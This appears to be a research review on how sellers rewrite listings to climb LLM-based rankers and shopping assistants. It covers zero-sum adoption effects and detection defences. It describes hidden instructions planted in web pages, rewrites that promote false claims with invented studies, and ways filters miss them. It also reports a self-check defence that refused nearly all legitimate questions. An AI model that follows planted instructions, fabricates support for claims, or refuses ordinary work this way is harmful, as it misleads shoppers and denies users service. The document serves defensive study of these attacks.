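When one source moves up a ranked list, others move down, so if all of them rewrite, the average gain in rank is zero, however strongly the ranker responds to the new style. Most of the experiments so far changed one target and left its competitors alone. Their results apply to an early adopter and are little evidence of what happens in a market where most sellers use the same cheap tool.

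### Ten kettles

Suppose a ranker gives ten kettles scores from 10 down to 1, and a rewrite adds 2.5 points to any kettle's score. The kettle in eighth place starts with 3 points. If only its seller rewrites, its score rises to 5.5 and it overtakes the two kettles directly above it to come sixth. Those two each drop one place.

Now suppose that the sellers in second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth place rewrite. Each rises one place, and each of the other five falls one. If all ten rewrite, every score goes up by 2.5 and the original order does not change.

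| Other sellers who rewrite | Eighth kettle's place if its seller rewrites | Its place if the seller does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6th | 8th |
| Four | 7th | 9th |
| All nine | 8th | 10th |

In every row, the seller ranks two places higher with the rewrite than without it. Once every seller has rewritten, the seller is back at its starting rank, but it would drop to last place if it returned to the old text. Rewriting therefore still helps even when the net gain is zero, because each seller now needs it to keep the same place.

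The arithmetic holds for any ranker that orders the whole list. The ranks of *n* candidates always add up to the same total, so if *m* sellers rewrite and gain *g* places on average, the others must lose

> loss per seller who did not rewrite = *m* × *g* / (*n* − *m*)

If *m* rewriting sellers start evenly spread over a list of *n*, their average gain can't exceed (*n* − *m*)/2 places. In a list of ten, the limit is 4.5 places for one seller, 2.5 for five and zero for ten.

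The example assumes that the rewrite helps every kettle equally. If it helps some more than others, the order can change when everyone uses it, but the average gain in rank will still be zero.

### The adoption experiment

Puerto and colleagues measured this decline with their own rewrites. The adoption rate, α, is the share of documents in a list that use a method. For each rate, they averaged the gain over the adopters only:

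> Δ(α) = average of (citation rank when nobody rewrites − citation rank at adoption rate α)

They then summarized the whole curve by the area under it:

> AUC = ∫ Δ(α) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

A list contains a whole number of documents, so the curve joins separate measurements of the gain with straight lines. A larger area under the curve means a larger average gain for a seller who doesn't know how many rivals use the same method.

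The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as both rewriter and ranker, with up to ten adopters per list. It tested the composite rewrite and LLM Guidance in retail and video games, the methods and domains where a single adopter gained most. In each case, the gain per adopter fell steadily as adoption rose, towards zero at full adoption. LLM Guidance had the larger area under the curve of gain against adoption, but the amounts are small. A lone retail adopter of LLM Guidance gained 0.36 places. If that gain fell in a straight line to zero as adoption rose from 10% to 100% of the list, the area would be about 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.36, or 0.16.

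Puerto and colleagues correctly conclude that the game is zero-sum and congested, meaning that each new adopter dilutes the benefit for the rest. But arithmetic almost entirely explains why the benefit ends near zero once every source rewrites. (It need not be exactly zero, because their ranker named only five of the ten products.) The same would happen whether the rewrites made every listing far more useful or just added empty praise, so the curve can't be used to tell which they did.

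It also compares each adopter's rank with its rank before anyone rewrote. In that comparison, the eighth kettle stays eighth. To measure what a seller would lose by not rewriting, researchers have to track the unedited documents too. Martinez recommends doing this at adoption rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

### When everyone loses

In a ranked list the gains and losses cancel out, but a shopping assistant can also recommend fewer products or none. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this case in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They set up web pages for invented products and hid instructions to the model in some of them. They asked Bing Copilot, and Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity, to recommend one of four competing listings, and varied how many of the four pages contained hidden instructions.

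Attacking raised a product's recommendation rate no matter how many rivals were already doing it. But when many pages contained attacks, every product did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks. Nestaas and colleagues call this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it.

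The tests used 2024 systems, and the queries directed them to the researchers' own website. They also involved overt manipulation, which can trigger a refusal. Ordinary sales copy is much less likely to do so, so sellers who all made stylistic rewrites would more likely end up where they started, despite the effort of rewriting. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) extends the dilemma to sellers who compete repeatedly and works out when they would refrain from attacking, but its analysis is purely theoretical.

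Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, put the cost of rewriting into a formula. A publisher's payoff is

> *u*(*i*) = *r*(*i*) − λ(*i*) × *d*(*i*)

Here *r*(*i*) is the publisher's share of the credit in an answer, *d*(*i*) is how far the text has moved from its original version, and λ(*i*) is the penalty for moving it. The shares of credit add up to 1, so the publishers' payoffs add up to 1 minus their total penalties, and rewriting can only lower that sum.

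Users can still gain as publishers revise, because their welfare in this model depends on how close the answer is to the question and how close the credited texts are to the answer, and both can improve. Neither measures truth, so a kettle listing could move closer to the question by claiming a feature the kettle lacks. Dekel and colleagues also prove that publishers may never settle on stable texts if the platform gives all the credit to the closest text.

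### Twenty rounds of chasing the winners

In CHASE, the simulation in which separate models rank, rewrite and judge documents, Gao and colleagues (August 2026) studied repeated rewriting by a whole population of authors. They started with 20 queries in each of the six domains that Puerto and colleagues had used, with five to ten documents per query. Each round worked as follows:

1. The ranker read the documents for each query in five shuffled orders, and the simulation averaged the ranks.
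2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, including length, headings, citation density and statistic density. It picked the five features that best separated the two groups and took the winners' average on each as a target.
3. Each losing document had a chance of about 29% of being chosen for a rewrite. The rewriter moved the chosen ones towards the targets, under instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.

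Because the texts moved towards the winners' features by design, the informative result is which features the statistical model chose. A little under half of the published top predictors concerned length and layout, such as word count, paragraph count, lists and bold type. Most of the others concerned wording, such as vocabulary variety and how closely the text matched the query. Citation density was among the strongest predictors in news and debate in the later rounds, but a strong predictor can be linked to either higher or lower ranks. In some domains, several features related to evidence went with lower ranks, so the rewriter would have been moving texts towards fewer signs of evidence. Statistic density was one of the 25 features but is not in the published lists of top predictors. The simulation therefore gives little support to the idea that competition fills every page with figures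 and references.

The table compares the start with round 20. Similarity is the average likeness of documents competing for the same query, where 1 means identical. The correlation measures how well closeness to the winners' features predicts quality. The last column gives scores for the answers the ranking model wrote from the documents. In the first three rows, the score measures whether the recommended products met the request, and in the last three, it measures how many checklist points the answer covered.

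| Domain | Similarity | Quality, 1 to 5 | Correlation with quality | Change in answer score, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.731 → 0.720 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.110 → 0.063 | −1.3 |
| Video games | 0.334 → 0.348 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.129 → 0.062 | +0.3 |
| Books | 0.406 → 0.419 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.022 → 0.004 | +0.1 |
| Web questions | 0.513 → 0.517 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.202 → 0.095 | −14.6 |
| News | 0.517 → 0.524 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.164 → 0.060 | −3.3 |
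| Debate | 0.626 → 0.628 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.104 → 0.039 | +2.7 |

Diversity hardly changed, though retail texts became slightly more varied. Average quality, which combines accuracy, completeness and usefulness, fell by only about 0.03 on the five-point scale across the six domains. The clearest loss for users was in web questions, where the answers covered 14.6 points less of the checklist. This may be peculiar to those questions, since each domain had only 20 queries and no other domain showed a similar drop.

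The falling correlation is the most consistent result. Although the 25 features became better at separating winners from losers in every domain, looking like a winner became a weaker sign of quality. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

The correlations did not fall steadily, though. In news, the correlation was higher at round 15 (0.191) than at the start. The comparison with randomly chosen targets is also uneven, because in debate that control started at 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

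The rewriter also introduced some errors. A separate model audited 3,472 rewrites and found fabrication in 3.4% of them. Gao and colleagues argue that these errors did not build up, because the pass rate did not fall in later rounds. But the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so a false claim added in round 3 would count as part of the original in round 10. A document that never won would be due for about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If the risk is the same each time, about 18% of such documents would pick up at least one fabrication.

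Earlier work on conventional rankers found a greater loss of variety. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) had small language models compete as authors over 30 rounds. The models reduced the diversity of the texts more than student authors had, even though the prompt discouraged copying. The models could read the winning documents, whereas the rewriter in CHASE received only numerical targets, which probably explains much of the difference. Copying the winner is a sensible strategy when past rankings are the only clue to how the ranker orders documents. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence of such copying among human authors, among models, and in contests between the two.

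### Choosing what rivals have not used

If a style loses value as rivals adopt it, an author can read the rivals' texts first and pick a different style. *Beyond the Vacuum* (August 2026) automates this choice. It starts from fifteen strategies that can be combined in 32,768 ways, including quotations, statistics, conciseness and structured formatting.

For each training query, a search procedure tried up to 50 combinations on one of five pages and measured the page's share of the resulting answer. A small model, Gemma 4 E2B, then learned from pairs of similar combinations in which one had clearly done better. Once trained, it reads the query and all five pages, reasons about them and recommends a combination for the target page. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, does the rewriting.

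To simulate competition, the researchers rewrote zero to four of the other pages. The rewrites alternated among a random combination of strategies, added quotations, and AutoGEO's rules. The table gives the target page's position-adjusted share of the answer in per cent, first with unedited rivals and then averaged over all five adoption rates.

| Target's text | gpt-oss-120b: unedited rivals | gpt-oss-120b: all rates | Llama 3.3 70B: unedited rivals | Llama 3.3 70B: all rates |
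|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.0 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Best fixed style | 23.4 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Fixed all-in-one prompt | 22.4 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| AgenticGEO | 28.0 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| Competitor-aware choice | 32.6 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 25.9 |

An unedited page lost two points on gpt-oss-120b as its rivals rewrote theirs. When all four rivals rewrote, pages rewritten in a single fixed style had a smaller share than an unedited page had when nobody rewrote. The competitor-aware method lost 11.4% of its share as adoption rose from zero to 80%, the smallest decline of any method.

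The best fixed style on gpt-oss-120b also changed, from conciseness to structured formatting. Quotations, which some rivals also used, lost more than most styles. On Llama, however, quotations stayed the best fixed style throughout, so authors do not always benefit from switching when rivals use the same style.

It is less certain that reading the rivals' texts produced the gain. The paper argues that awareness of competitors becomes more valuable as optimization spreads, but this holds for only one of the two models. On Llama, the lead over AgenticGEO shrank from 2.75 points with unedited rivals to 2.26 on average. The researchers also did not test a version of their model that could see only the target, so some of the advantage may come from having learned good combinations in general.

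Even when all four rival pages were also rewritten, only the target used the new method. If all five pages used it, their average share would be 20%, because the shares add up to 100%.

A model judge scored the rewrites behind the large gain at 4.90 out of ten for faithfulness to the source, down from 8.29 for unedited pages. The score for well-attributed claims also fell, from 6.15 to 4.18, while coverage of key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. The paper calls this an expected trade-off, because the faithfulness score penalizes true additions as well as invented ones. However, the prompts gave the rewriter no source for checking new facts, so it is hard to assume that most of the additions were true. Conciseness, the best fixed style on gpt-oss-120b with unedited rivals, increased visibility with a much smaller loss of faithfulness, scoring 7.99.

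### Better-informed users or louder texts?

Suppose ten kettle sellers all rewrite their listings. If each moved the capacity and the hot-surface warning to the top, every shopper would find those facts sooner. If each instead called its kettle the definitive choice, a confident tone, which might once have helped the ranker identify a well-tested product, would no longer do so. The average rank gain is zero in both cases, so judging whether the rewrites improved quality or exploited the ranker requires examining the texts and what users receive.

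That evidence points towards a mild form of the second outcome. Quality in CHASE rose clearly only in retail and fell in books and web questions, whereas it should have risen across the domains if competition made texts more informative. The most visible rewrites in *Beyond the Vacuum* covered more key points, which is a benefit if the points are true, but were much less faithful to their sources. Neither experiment found a general collapse in quality.

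*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) tests surface competition more directly. In its simulation, website owners repeatedly rewrote the profiles that a user's AI agent used to choose sites, while the documents on those sites stayed the same. Owners who adapted their profiles gained 48.6% more exposure, but the quality of the agent's choices ended 1.25 points lower than when profiles were fixed. The profiles barely changed in the last 20 days, so competition had more or less settled on the worse outcome. Because owners could change only their profiles, the results can't be used to determine whether real sellers would compete by rewriting their self-descriptions or by adding useful facts.

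A fairer test would have every seller in a list rewrite, once under a strict truthfulness rule and once without it, then measure which products shoppers choose. None of these studies ran such a test.

Paid promotion aimed at these systems already operates on a large scale. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced one network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional placements. The network accounted for between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages that nine American and Chinese answer engines cited in the study's tests, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. Most of that material is new promotional articles rather than rewritten product listings, so a shopper's assistant may be reading several pages that the same seller has paid for.

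## Can a platform detect or discount these rewrites?

A platform can detect many of these rewrites, but a filter strict enough to remove most of their gains also flags sellers who rewrote nothing. Detectors look for signs that a text was optimized, so they can flag an honest edit and may miss a plainly worded falsehood. Shoppers need to know whether the claims are true, and having the ranker compare claims across sources addresses that more directly. In SafeGEO, this halved the promotion of flawed products on one model, but many flawed products still reached the top three.

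### Three signals a platform could read

Nimase and colleagues tested three signals that a platform could compute for each description. The simplest is a filter that flags any description containing an entry from a list of 24 promotional words and 54 phrases, such as "best", "ultimate" and "top choice". It would flag the blender described as "the ultimate choice for families", but also a kettle sold with "a two-year guarantee", because "guarantee" is on the list. It would miss the rewritten Harlow description, which cites unnamed experts and an unsourced 92% but contains no listed word.

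Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

> perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it))

Security researchers proposed perplexity filters to catch optimized strings, whose odd token sequences are very hard to predict. A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited description by that of the original, so a ratio above 1 means the edit made the text less predictable.

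The third signal is the probability that a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to "Yes" when asked whether any part of a description is there to sway a ranker rather than help a buyer. The judge can respond to meaning as well as vocabulary, but it has neither the earlier version of the text nor any independent facts about the product.

### How much gain each filter removes

The word list flags an average of 6% of the original descriptions across the five datasets. To compare the two filters fairly, Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. They then calculated how much rank gain would remain if the platform restored the original text whenever a filter flagged an edit.

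The table shows the six strongest rewrites, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter and Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker. The last column shows results with both filters applied, set so that together they flag about 10% of originals.

| Rewrite | NRG with no filter | Judge flags | NRG left after judge | Word list flags | NRG left after word list | NRG left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 74% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
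| Quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 40% | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 63% | 0.030 | 42% | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 19% | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 31% | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 18% | 0.075 | 39% | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge removed about four-fifths of the gain from added quotations but only about a seventh of the gain from the composite. The word list removed almost nine-tenths of the composite's gain but left most of the gain from statistics. A rewrite can add a figure such as "92% of owners" without using promotional words, whereas the composite's prompt asks for persuasive copy and usually produces it.

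The judge also tended to flag the less successful composites. The published averages imply that those it flagged had gained about 0.05 NRG on average, while those that passed had gained about 0.16. More than 90% of the composites that moved their target to first place passed. The word list mostly removed the more effective composites, since those it flagged had gained about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.06 for the rest.

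With both filters applied, no rewrite gained more than 0.046 NRG, or about four-tenths of a place in a list of ten. The authoritative-tone and LLM Guidance rewrites still kept more than half of their original gains.

Perplexity did not help detect the six strongest rewrites. Their ratios of rewritten to original perplexity were all below 1, including 0.43 for the composite and 0.36 for LLM Guidance, so the edited text was more predictable than the seller's original. This is unsurprising, since language models tend to choose likely words, which are easy for other models to predict. The optimized strings were less predictable than the original text, with ratios of 1.56 to 8.97. A platform could flag unusually predictable text instead, but it would then also flag a lot of ordinary machine-written copy.

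These rates may be too optimistic. Nimase and colleagues used one judge with one prompt, and no method in the benchmark had adapted its text to that judge.

### Why good separation can give a weak filter

The judge scores a randomly chosen composite higher than a randomly chosen original description 91% of the time. This share is called the AUROC, and chance would be 50%. But at the chosen threshold, the judge flags only 31% of composites.

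A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge scores 20 untouched kettle descriptions and 10 rewrites:

| Descriptions | Scores |
|---|---|
| 17 plain originals | 0.1 each |
| 3 boastful originals | 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 7 mild rewrites | 0.5 each |
| 3 strong rewrites | 0.9 each |

Pairing each of the ten rewrites with each of the 20 originals gives 200 pairs. Each of the seven mild rewrites outscores 17 originals and each of the three strong ones outscores all 20, so the rewrite scores higher in 179 pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.90. But to limit false alarms to one of the 20 originals, the platform must set the threshold above 0.6, where the filter catches only the three strong rewrites. A threshold of 0.5 would catch all ten rewrites but would also flag 15% of the sellers who had rewritten nothing.

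AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across every possible threshold, including many that no platform would accept. If a filter has to spare honest sellers, its threshold depends on the few original listings with the highest scores, which can include boastful copy written without a language model.

Differences between catalogues make the problem worse. Nimase and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each dataset and then averaged, so their result doesn't reflect whether descriptions in one dataset all score higher than those in another. Such differences do affect a single threshold used for all datasets. When they chose a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on four datasets and applied it to the fifth, it flagged 13 of the 30 originals in STSData (43%) and none in Ragroll. They recommend setting a separate threshold for each catalogue. That requires a sample of descriptions that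 the platform knows to be unoptimized, which will be harder to find as more sellers use rewriters.

### What false alarms cost ordinary sellers

If most listings have not been rewritten, even a 6% false-positive rate can make many of the flags wrong. At the rates above, in a set of 1,000 listings that includes 100 composite rewrites, the judge would flag 31 of the rewrites and 54 of the 900 untouched listings, so almost two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The word list would flag 74 rewrites and also 54 untouched listings, so about 42% of its flags would be wrong.

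The harm from a false flag depends on how the platform responds to it. In Nimase and colleagues' calculation, the platform only restores the original text, which doesn't harm an innocent seller because their listing already uses that text. A marketplace that keeps old versions could do this for an edited listing, but a new listing has no earlier version to restore.

A platform could instead demote flagged listings, which Bagga and colleagues called for in their ranking prompt. If a false alarm sends a listing from third place to tenth, the seller loses seven places, whereas the average composite gained its seller only about one. A platform that demotes flagged listings therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate than one that sends them to a human reviewer.

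The errors would also affect some sellers and publishers more than others. The word list flagged none of the originals in STSData but 20% of those in the sample from Puerto and colleagues, where web pages, news and debate articles use words such as "first", "must" and "leading" in their ordinary senses.

### Optimized text or machine-written text?

A seller who uses a language model to correct their grammar may leave some of the same traces as one who uses it to climb the ranking. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, tested whether detectors can tell the two uses apart. They built 3,200 texts from 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. The unoptimized texts were web pages from before October 2022, copies that a model had polished, and new model-written articles that were not meant to gain visibility. The optimized texts came from eight families of methods, including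 Aggarwal and colleagues' styles and AutoGEO.

Pangram, a commercial service for spotting AI-written text, had an F1 score of 0.876, where 1 is perfect and flagging every text would score 0.770. But it was largely detecting machine writing, as its makers intended, rather than optimization. Its results for separate groups imply that it flagged about 81% of the unoptimized articles written by a model, compared with about 4% of the unoptimized texts written by people. A classifier based on perplexity scored 0.781 and one based on keyword frequency scored 0.770, so neither was much better than flagging everything.

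Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of texts. If *z* is the detector's score, each set of pairs adds a penalty to the usual classification error:

> penalty for an optimized pair = max(0, 2 − *z*(optimized) + *z*(original))
>
> penalty for a polished pair = |*z*(polished) − *z*(original)|

If an optimized version scores only 0.5 above its original, the penalty is 1.5, which trains the detector to widen the gap between their scores. If polishing alone moves the score by 0.5 in either direction, the penalty is 0.5, which trains the detector to score polished and unpolished text alike.

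This raised the F1 score of one small model, ModernBERT, from 0.862 to 0.944. The bias against machine-written text shrank but did not disappear. The group results imply that the detector still flagged about 12% of unoptimized AI-written articles and under 1% of unoptimized human-written ones. A seller who drafts listings with a chatbot, perhaps to write in a second language, would therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

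Chu and colleagues applied the detector to 10,095 live pages that Google Search or a Gemini model with Google Search had returned for real users' queries. It flagged 898 (8.9%). Pages with more recent modification dates were flagged more often (7.0% for 2024 and 16.4% for 2026), but only a fifth of all pages had a usable date.

Nobody knows which of these pages their owners had optimized, and Chu and colleagues call the figures estimates. The main test implies a false-positive rate of about 4% across all unoptimized texts. If that rate held on the live web, nearly half of the flagged pages would be false alarms. In another test, the unoptimized pages all dated from before October 2022, and the rate was about 1%. At that rate, about a tenth of the flags would be wrong. Growth in machine-written pages could also account for part of the rise since 2024.

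They also checked flagged pages and rated 69% of the references as low in verifiability, mostly because they led to sites with little editorial accountability. The rating doesn't measure whether a claim is true or whether the source supports it. Without the same audit of unflagged pages, the 69% figure can't show that optimized pages cite worse sources than others.

### Optimized text or false text?

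Even if a platform could detect optimized text perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to demote it, because optimized text can be true and useful. Some platforms encourage optimization. Chu and colleagues cite Amazon's advice to sellers that understanding how its shopping assistant interprets product information can help them write more effective listings. The detector flagged 11 of the 54 Amazon pages in the live sample. If Amazon demoted such pages, it could be penalizing sellers for following its own advice.

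GEO Defender, from *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), treats optimization itself as an attack. The paper notes that a rewritten page can stay faithful to the original, so fact-checking won't catch it. The features that raise its rank, such as statistics and citations, also appear in good pages that nobody has optimized. The paper defines an attack by its malicious purpose, but purpose isn't visible in the text, and in the training examples the rewritten page is always the attack.

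Their defence adjusts a small reranking model, which chooses the pages that the answering model will read. Let *P*(*d*) be the probability that the reranker assigns to page *d* when it compares all the candidates. The adjustment for each page is

> *r*(*d*) = log(*P*(*d*) after training / *P*(*d*) before training)

If a page's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, *r* is about −1.4. Training pushes *r* for the rewritten page below *r* for both its original and another relevant page. Another term keeps the adjustments for the two unaltered pages close together, to preserve the reranker's ability to assess relevance. A second stage gives the answering model written guidance, drawn from earlier successes and failures, about which sources to rely on.

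Li and colleagues report that the average success rate of seven attack methods on five models fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the answers retained 94.12% of their use of benign evidence. These results are much better than those of any filter above, and the training needed only 36 examples. However, the benign pages used in training had not been rewritten, so a high retention rate is weak evidence of how honest rewrites fare. In the toaster example, the seller of toaster A explained in plain words what full-height elements and a damped carriage do. A reranker trained on the original page and this rewrite would learn to prefer the original jargon.

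*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) separated honest from false rewrites. For each of 247 questions from the 2024 GEO query set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five source pages in two ways. One version could use authoritative phrasing, clearer structure and citations, but only with facts already in the source. The other used similar techniques to support a specific false claim, citing invented authorities and studies. Three open models then wrote answers from the retrieved passages. An attack scored 1 if the answer stated the false claim without hedging, and 0.5 if the answer hedged or also gave the truth.

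The table shows the average success of the false rewrites and the share of passages that each filter blocked.

| Filter | Attack success | Blocked: original pages | Blocked: honest rewrites | Blocked: false rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 10.3% |

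Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters built to catch content such as threats or abuse, which a fluent article with a false claim doesn't contain. Zheng and colleagues trained C-GEO Guard, a small detector, for this task, using honest rewrites of the same pages as counterexamples. It almost halved the attacks' success without blocking honest rewrites more often than original pages. The blocking rates seem to cover all the passages supplied for a question, most of which came from the four unchanged pages, so C-GEO Guard's 10.3% probably understates the share of false passages it caught.

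This is the best evidence so far that a filter can spare honest optimization. But C-GEO Guard doesn't check facts. It compares each passage with the typical features of known attacks, so it may be detecting the invented studies and endorsements that usually accompanied the false claim. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages using a separately written prompt, attack success fell only from 50.6% to 34.4%. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

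Another defence tested was a self-check, in which the answering model judged whether the retrieved passages supported its draft. This can't expose a false source, because the source does support the false claim. On Qwen, the check blocked 12 answers written from clean pages and only 8 written from attacked ones. On Llama 4 Scout, attack success fell to 0.4%, but the check also refused 98.4% of the clean questions, so testing only the attacks would have made it look like an excellent defence.

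Zheng and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian made Llama 4 Scout's answers worse on 74 questions and better on only 57. Most of those changes were probably random variation between runs, because Granite Guardian blocked only about 17 of some 2,780 passages in that condition, far too few to have changed the answers to 131 questions. Zheng and colleagues instead suggest that it removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

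### Making the recommender check its evidence

Instead of judging the seller's style, a platform can change how the ranker uses the seller's text. In SafeGEO, where misleading seller pages promoted products that failed the shopper's requirements, Wen and colleagues tested five changes to the recommender's instructions:

- Defensive prompt: the ranker requires clear support for important claims and treats them as uncertain when sources disagree.
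- Context balancing: it compares claims across all the sources so that one prominent page doesn't dominate.
- Instruction filtering: it ignores any commands in the sources but keeps the supported facts.
- Rationale elicitation: it gives a short reason and cites source lines for each top recommendation.
- Evidence breakdown: before ranking, it lists the support for each important claim and the evidence against it.

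In the transcription-software case, an evidence breakdown would record that the seller's page lists single sign-on with the cheapest plan while the pricing page does not. The ranker's input would then include this contradiction when it orders the products.

The table gives percentages averaged over the eight realistic attacks. Quality is the utility-weighted score for the top five. The top row shows honest pages in the same format, with no defence applied.

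| Condition | Flawed target in top three: Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | Quality: Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful pages | 3.4 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Attack, no defence | 79.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 59.2 |
| Defensive prompt | 64.5 | 67.3 | 88.2 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
| Context balancing | 68.1 | 73.8 | 87.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 62.6 |
| Instruction filtering | 77.4 | 81.3 | 90.5 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 60.1 |
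| Rationale elicitation | 64.6 | 85.8 | 93.2 | 39.9 | 57.8 | 37.6 |
| Evidence breakdown | 49.9 | 39.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 56.3 |

Evidence breakdown worked best against the flawed products on all three models, with a drop of 39.2 points on Qwen. It also reduced the share of first choices that broke a hard requirement, from 83.7% to 42.1% on Qwen and from 75.6% to 46.6% on Gemma. But the flawed products still reached the top three in 39% to 73% of cases, far more often than they did with truthful pages.

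On Devstral, evidence breakdown also lowered the overall quality of the list, so removing one bad product didn't ensure that better ones replaced it. On Qwen, quality under attack with evidence breakdown was about 11 points higher than with truthful pages and no defence, so the method must have helped the model rank products in general as well as resist the attack.

Asking the ranker for reasons was unreliable. It kept some flawed products out of Gemma's top three, but the quality of the top five fell by almost 29 points. On Qwen and Devstral, it let more flawed products in. A ranker that only has to justify its choice can cite the seller's page, whereas evidence breakdown makes it look for contrary evidence before choosing.

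Instruction filtering changed the flawed products' placement by at most three points, and on Qwen it slightly improved their placement. Only two of the eight realistic attacks contain an instruction to the model, and the standard prompt already told rankers to ignore instructions in the sources. The other six work through claims and presentation, which the filter does not remove.

Wen and colleagues compared the defences on the attacked lists, so the results don't show how the same checks would affect an honest seller. A large brand usually has reviews and specification sheets to confirm its claims, while a small shop may have only its own page. A ranker that requires independent support could mark down the small shop's true claims along with another seller's false ones.
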